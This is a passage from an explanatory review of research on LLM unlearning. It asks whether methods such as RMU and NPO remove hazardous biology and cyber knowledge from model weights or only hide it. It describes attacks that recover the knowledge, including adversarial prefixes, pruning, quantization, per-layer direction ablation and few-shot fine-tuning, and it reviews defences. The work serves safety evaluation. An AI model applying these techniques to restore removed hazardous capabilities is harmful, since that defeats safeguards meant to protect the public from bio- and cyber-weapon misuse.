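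Łucki and colleagues may still have searched over the two cut-offs, which set how many weights count as important on each list. Wei and colleagues tried many combinations, with values from 0.1% to 90%. Łucki and colleagues don't report their settings, but they call their sets "minimal", which suggests that they also tried several. Choosing the best of a thousand combinations provides only about ten bits of information. It could inflate a score by a few points through luck, but RMU's gain in biology was 24 points.

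So most of the recovered knowledge was very likely already in the model before pruning. A direct test would be to prune a model that never learned the material and see whether its score stays at chance. Łucki and colleagues report no such control. For Zephyr-7B, it would require training a comparable model from scratch on data with that material filtered out.

### Compression that ignores the forget set

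Other work on compression comes closer to this test. Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. In October 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that this routine step can undo unlearning. The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

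$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. If $\max|w|$ is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 30 to 33. Rounding to 4 bits erases this change because both values become 25, but rounding to 8 bits preserves it because they become about 29.7 and 32.8.

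Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly because developers want to preserve its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding to 4 bits therefore gives the original and unlearned models nearly the same weights. They tested this on models that had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and had then unlearned them. Among methods with a retain term, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits had little effect, as the explanation predicts.

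They also tested a control that is missing for pruning, a model fine-tuned without the forget set. One measure was how closely a model could continue passages from the novels word for word. 4-bit quantization raised this score from 13.0 to 75.6 for a model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term, while the control's score went from 14.3 to 13.6. On questions about the news articles, the control's score rose slightly, from 33.1 to 36.0, but the unlearned models gained far more in most cases. Plain rounding also does not use the forget set, so the supermask objection does not apply here.

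Zhang and colleagues' result for RMU is less convincing because the model was already broken before quantization, scoring zero even on questions it was supposed to keep answering. Quantization raised its word-for-word recall from 14.2 to 50.5, but repairing a broken model is different from undoing unlearning in one that works.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, extends the finding to magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights regardless of their function. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and facts about invented authors, which the model could not have seen before. After RMU, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.067. This rose to 0.649 with 4-bit quantization and to 0.963 with the smallest 20% of weights pruned. A model trained without those facts averaged 0.104.

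As an explanation, the post also reports that the largest unlearning changes tended to fall on small weights, which magnitude pruning deletes first. This would be good evidence for the obfuscation view, because pruning chooses weights without using the forget set. But it is only a lead to follow up, because the author describes the work as a first attempt at AI safety research, the forum's automated screening rejected the post under its rule against machine-written text, and the post gives no results for pruning the model trained without the facts.

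Quantization has since become a common test for new unlearning methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes it as one of the easiest attacks because it needs no special prompts or further optimisation on the forget set. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that knowledge returned after 4-bit quantization with every gradient-based method tested, though the reported recovery gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. Some newer methods resist quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning on WMDP survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights whose neighbours also score well on forgetting, so that rounding undoes less of the unlearning.

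Passing this test doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed. According to Zhang and colleagues, unlearning survives rounding when it changes the weights enough, and their remedy was to train the most relevant parts of the model with a larger learning rate. But a large change, like a small one, can suppress knowledge without removing it.

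## How far the results carry: access, measurement and later tests

Pruning, quantizing and fine-tuning a model all require a copy of its weights. RMU's makers had promised protection only against black-box attackers. A defender of RMU can therefore accept that the weights still contain the knowledge but still argue that an AI company's customers can't reach it.

### Who can reach the weights

Łucki and colleagues reply that when weights are public, everyone has the access their attacks need. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against tampering, reports that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones and describes tampering as increasingly accessible. Łucki and colleagues also say that they were asking what the weights contain. That justifies the attacks as a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge, but it does not refute the narrower claim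 made for RMU.

Several black-box attacks on unlearned models have had some success. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite earlier work in which hand-written jailbreaks broke RMU although many automated attacks had failed. Łucki and colleagues report that Doshi and Stickland recovered a moderate amount of knowledge in November 2024 by putting worked examples in the prompt. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, used an automated black-box search to draw out answers that ordinary test questions had not, but the search had access to the correct answers.

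White-box tests may also help to predict black-box failures. In 2024 Che, Casper and colleagues ran off-the-shelf attacks on eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all eight vulnerable to some extent. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the successor paper, reports that the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlates with the success of prompt attacks held back for the comparison. A company could therefore attack its own model's weights or activations to learn something about jailbreaks nobody has found yet. But the correlation doesn't guarantee that a prompt can extract every piece of knowledge that tampering brings out.

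A company that serves a model can also add protections outside it. Hu and colleagues point out that their relearning attack leaves the user's prompts unchanged, so a simple prompt filter might stop it. A filter doesn't help once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave it out.

### Is unlearning better than refusal training?

Even if knowledge survives both unlearning and refusal training, unlearning might still protect better by being harder to undo. Łucki and colleagues compared the two using three interventions besides the prefix and pruning attacks.

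One of them removes a direction from the model's activations. At each layer $\ell$, Łucki and colleagues averaged the activations on hazardous questions, once for the protected model and once for the original. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction that the protection added. They then subtracted from each activation $h$ whatever part of it lies along that direction:

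$$\hat{r}_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{prot}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{orig}}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{\text{prot}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{orig}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r}_\ell)\,\hat{r}_\ell$$

If an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction runs along the first axis, the result is (0, 4). The weights don't change.

For the second intervention, Łucki and his colleagues fine-tuned the models on five samples from the forget set. The third, called the logit lens, reads an answer from a middle layer by treating its activations as if they came from the last layer and checking which of the letters A to D scores highest. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy, with the recovered share in brackets.

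| Intervention | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Removing directions | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Reading out the best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

RMU does best on the readout and worst on the other two tests. The readout result agrees with the probes that RMU's developers used as evidence that the knowledge had been removed, but removing directions from the same model restores all of the lost accuracy. Reading a model's activations can therefore reveal almost nothing even when its weights still hold the answers.

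Arditi and Chughtai had removed a single direction across all layers, which brought accuracy back only to 54.2%. Using a separate direction for each layer recovered the rest of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the remaining knowledge was hidden, not deleted. Removing directions at only the three layers that RMU edits was enough for full recovery.

The attack can also work without the original model. When Łucki and colleagues computed the directions from the RMU model alone, by contrasting hazardous questions with ordinary MMLU ones, accuracy still rose to 54.6%, which recovered 72% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. This answers the objection that an attacker who had the original model could simply question that model instead. General ability fell slightly, to 53.7% on MMLU.

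NPO provides the strongest evidence for unlearning. In the plain question format, each of the five attacks, including the prefixes and pruning, recovered a smaller share of the unlearned knowledge from NPO than from DPO. Łucki and colleagues call this a sign of "deep unlearning". They add that their version of NPO loses more general ability. It did lose more than RMU, but less than DPO.

Some of NPO's apparent resistance comes from damage done by the attack. Removing directions lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, and a model damaged this way will miss questions whether or not it still contains the relevant knowledge. In cybersecurity, the same attack lowered the MMLU score to chance level.

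The results of fine-tuning on the retain set are harder to reconcile with deep unlearning. For biology, this set consists of scientific articles that Łucki and colleagues treat as disjoint from the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on ten samples raised accuracy to 52.7% for NPO, 57.0% for DPO and 61.6% for RMU, and a thousand samples fully restored all three. A thousand samples of general biology might teach a model a few of the answers, but ten can't teach it hundreds, and ten were enough to recover two thirds of the accuracy NPO had removed. NPO seems to hide knowledge somewhat better than refusal training does, at least in this small comparison with one model of each kind.

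### What a WMDP score leaves out

All these figures are scores on a multiple-choice test. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, methods that edit weights commonly assume that the answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. Łucki and colleagues' attacks are evidence that a low score is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

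A high score can also be hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger found that some WMDP questions test skills and that others draw on the same piece of information, so they made a version with less overlap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) were concerned that models can exploit shortcuts in the multiple-choice format, and added one subset of questions chosen to resist shortcuts and another in which the model has to complete a statement.

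Scores can overstate or understate a model's ability to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that lacked the hazardous knowledge, but the models could still use that knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. A score near chance is therefore less reassuring for a model connected to the internet than for one working from memory.

None of this much weakens Łucki and colleagues' main conclusion, which is about knowledge and is based on models regaining answers without being taught them.

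### The missing control

The claim "without being taught them" needs to be checked against a model that never saw the hazardous data, a control that was missing for pruning. Fine-tuning needs this control even more, because training can teach a model new facts or better test technique as well as uncover knowledge it already had.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran this comparison on image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*, presented at NeurIPS 2025. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of the forgotten images right. Further training on only the retained images raised this to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images also scored 50%, but it stayed there after the same further training, so the retained images couldn't have supplied the missing accuracy. A model with no memory of the forgotten images gets 50% of them right, so that score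 alone isn't a sign of half-finished unlearning.

Retraining an image classifier takes little compute, but for a language model the control means repeating pretraining, the long first stage of its training. O'Brien and colleagues did this on a moderate scale, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. The stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, while the other used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to drop. They report no loss of unrelated abilities.

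O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times what models with safeguards added after training could resist. A model behaves this way when it has to learn a subject instead of recovering knowledge it already has. The researchers offer their models as a test bed for unlearning research. Running the prefix and pruning attacks on the filtered and unfiltered versions of a model would provide the comparison missing from Łucki and colleagues' work.

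Filtering training data is the most direct way to achieve the goal of unlearning, but it has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of their defences, including filtering combined with later safeguards, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt.

### Other tests of relearning

Deeb and Roger found a cheaper substitute for the control. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. They count the answer as fully removed only if

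$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the fact should end up with weights that don't predictably differ.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and unlearn them all. The attacker then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the rest. Because the retraining facts don't help the model work out the held-out ones, correct answers on the held-out fifth must come from information still in the weights.

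On Llama 3 8B, they tested RMU, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the attacked models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio doesn't subtract the unlearned model's starting score, so it looks higher than the recovered share used above. If the original model scores 64%, 88% of that is about 56%. If unlearning had reduced the score to 30%, the recovered share would be about 77%. This is close to what the prefixes and pruning recovered from RMU, though the attack and the model were different.

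The design works only if the facts are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger were most confident of this for the random birthdays of invented people, which they had to teach the model first. Unlearning held up better on these facts than on knowledge from pretraining. They take this as a warning that tests on freshly taught facts overstate robustness. That seems plausible, but leakage between the real-world facts might also explain some of the difference.

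Hu and colleagues revived unlearned material using loosely related public text, but their experiments left open how much of that material the text had retaught the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) re-examined the effect and found that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic, which plays only a limited role. If similar structure can revive a fact, the text is less likely to have retaught it, since structure alone doesn't contain the fact.

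*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) reports the broadest test. The researchers fine-tuned models protected by ten earlier defences on WMDP-Bio and counted the steps each needed to pass 60%. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and each defence failed at one or more of these rates. At the lowest rate, TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, rose from 29.0% to only 30.7% in 510 steps, so it would have looked robust if no other rate had been tested. At the highest rate, it passed 60% in 66 steps.

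One of the ten was a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, so the test includes a rough version of the missing control. At the highest rate, the nine defences applied after training lasted between 20 and 66 steps, with RMU at 23 and NPO at 46. The filtered model lasted 126 steps, although it started from a higher score than the others. An unprotected Llama model, which started from 48.2%, took 10 steps.

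The filtered model eventually reached 60% too, so reaching that score does not by itself prove hidden knowledge. This training can teach the material, or at least the test. The other nine models got there faster, which fits the view that they were partly recovering knowledge they still had. But the filtered model is also smaller and less capable than Llama, and might learn more slowly for that reason alone.

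### Methods that slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, held at every learning rate in that comparison. It multiplies some of the largest values in a few weight matrices by a huge factor and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same. But the loss becomes so steeply curved that fine-tuning either moves the weights too little to matter or breaks the model.

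SpecDef shows that a model can resist relearning even though the knowledge hasn't been removed. The treatment doesn't change the model's outputs, so any prompt that extracted knowledge before it should still work afterwards. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can undo this kind of defence. Splitting each affected layer into $k$ layers reduces a factor $M$ to $M^{1/k}$, so replacing one layer with four reduces a factor of 10,000 to 10. The researchers still consider such defences useful against accidental misuse.

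Two newer unlearning methods aim at the same weakness. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May, start from the observation that activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. Existing methods mainly change the activations along the high-variance directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses in $T$ steps is

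$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore takes the high-variance directions out of the unlearning loss.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's split of the facts. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on their WMDP-Bio questions. "MLP Breaking" in the table is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of certain parts of the model away from their original values. CIR is an earlier technique that filters shared directions out of the weight updates.

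| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row shows the best result here. Accuracy stays close to chance even after the attack, and MMLU falls by less than a point. However, most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU adds 3.3 points, measured on a held-out set of only about 29 questions.

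Xiao and colleagues tested their method against an adaptive attack. The attacker had access to the original model and fine-tuned the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. The enhanced GCG prefixes had a similar aim but left the weights unchanged. Accuracy rose only from 23.9% to 28.0% with their method, but returned to 64.7% for a model unlearned by gradient ascent. They didn't test jailbreaks or quantization, and they report no pruning attack. Pruning and prefixes are the obvious next tests, since both recovered knowledge from RMU models by means other than relearning.

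In November, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) presented BECON in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. BECON trains a model so that its loss on harmful data is nearly flat around the released weights. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss, so it starts slowly where the loss is flat. They added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B, the model Łucki and colleagues used, and fine-tuned the resulting model on samples from the forget set. With NPO alone, fine-tuning on 60 samples raised the WMDP-Bio score from about 26% to 63%, roughly the original model's score. With BECON added, the score reached 36%.

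The unlearning experiment varied the number of samples and the length of training, but did not include jailbreaks, pruning or any attack designed around the flat region. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". In a separate test, they trained Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests. With BECON, the model gave harmful replies to 1% of test prompts after 5 passes through the training data and to 52.5% after 100. The rate with TAR after 100 passes was only slightly higher, at 54.9%.
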